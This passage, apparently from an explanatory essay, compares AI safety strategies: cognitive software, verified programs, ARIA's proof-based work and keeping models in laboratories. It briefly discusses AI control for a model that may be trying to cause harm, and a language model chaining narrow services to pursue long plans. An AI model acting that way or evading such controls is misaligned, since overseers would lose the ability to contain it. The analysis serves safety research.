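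Conjecture, an AI company in London, has a similar plan that it calls cognitive software. It wants engineers to use as much ordinary code as possible and to keep neural networks in small, bounded roles, so that people can follow how the system reaches a result. Conjecture hopes this would keep engineers from building a very capable AI by accident, because they would know in advance what each new version could do. If they couldn't be sure a system would behave, they would choose not to build it. The company doesn't claim to solve the problem of giving a very capable AI good goals. Critics say developers often accept systems that are harder to understand in order to gain capability, and Conjecture agrees that whether to do so is a political choice that engineering can't settle.

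### Objections to relying on readable parts

Beren, a commenter on Skalse's post, raised two objections. Writing a readable program with general intelligence probably requires an AI that already has general intelligence. Writing such a program would also be fundamentally harder than training a learned one, because every known example of intelligence, whether a brain or a neural network, is a large mass of optimized computation.

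Skalse accepts the first point but doesn't think it matters, because he wants systems people can trust and never meant to avoid building general AI. He thinks the second is probably true to some extent, and repeats that interpretability would face the same limit. Beren seems right about general systems, especially given Legg's result that a predictor able to learn very complex sequences must itself be complex. The objection applies much less to a scheduling formula or an encryption library. It therefore limits the strategy to narrow tasks, which leaves out many of the jobs that make general AI valuable and dangerous.

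Narrow parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. A hospital might run two verified programs. One never prescribes a drug with less than two weeks' stock, so that patients can finish their courses. The other orders each month the amount prescribed the month before, to avoid waste. If a late delivery pushes a drug below two weeks' stock, prescriptions stop, the next order is zero, and the hospital never restocks the drug, even though both programs meet their specifications.

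A specification for the combined system would catch this, and part of ARIA's research is about proofs that still hold when components combine. That works when the designers know which programs will interact, but it is much harder when separate companies build them. A language model that chooses which narrow service to call next raises a further problem, because the combination can pursue long plans even though each service is limited.

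The general model that writes the code also has to be made safe. Skalse thinks this would be easier than making an independent agent safe, because writing software is a short-sighted task that doesn't require lasting goals. That argument is less convincing now than it was in 2023, because coding agents now run experiments for hours and revise their own plans. Segerie and Gédéon would keep the model in the laboratory and apply AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm. Proofs reduce the need to trust the model's code, but they don't stop someone from stealing the model or using it for something else. Ammann's open questions for ARIA also include how far frontier models will remain steerable through 2030.

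### Competition and coordination

A developer that sells access to a general model can release it without writing specifications for every use. A competitor that sells only audited programs must pay for each audit and will cover fewer tasks. The company that He and colleagues studied reviewed a smaller share of its code as output rose, even without direct competition over safety.

Segerie and Gédéon admit that an agreement to keep powerful models in laboratories looks very unstable and that the world isn't heading that way, but they argue that such coordination would be necessary even without their plan. This is a fair answer for anyone who already thinks autonomous general AI is too dangerous to release, but it means their plan can't make up for the lack of an agreement.

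The plans differ in how much agreement they need:

| Plan | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
| Drexler's AI services | Developers have to avoid combining services into one independent agent |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's provable systems | Chip makers and governments have to require proofs almost everywhere |
| Guaranteed Safe AI with a gatekeeper | Countries have to agree that powerful AI reaches users only after verification |
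| ARIA's current program | Operators have to adopt the verified software |
| Segerie and Gédéon's pull requests | Countries have to keep powerful models inside laboratories |
| Conjecture's cognitive software | Governments or customers have to favor systems people can follow |

ARIA's current program is the easiest to carry out because one power company can install a verified firewall whatever its competitors do. It also does the least to restrain general models.

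Checked software sometimes also has a commercial advantage. Lorica suggests that proofs could make AI coding faster. For example, an agent that has to keep lean-zip's central property proved can try aggressive optimizations and discard any that break the proof. Simple code can also be cheaper to run than a general model. These advantages should lead some companies to choose auditable software without any agreement, mainly for stable tasks they repeat very often.

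### Misuse

Checking a program protects people from its mistakes more than from misuse by its owner. A readable program that finds weaknesses in power grids would be dangerous even if its owner understood it fully. Segerie and Gédéon list leaked code as a risk of their plan. Readable code could also make misuse easier, because a thief could find and delete the line that sets a safety limit.

ARIA's approach protects potential victims instead. A proof can rule out a whole class of weaknesses before an attacker finds one. But ARIA estimates in its call for proposals that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on software itself. The rest involves methods such as phishing and compromised suppliers, and even perfectly verified software wouldn't stop an employee from being tricked into giving away a password.
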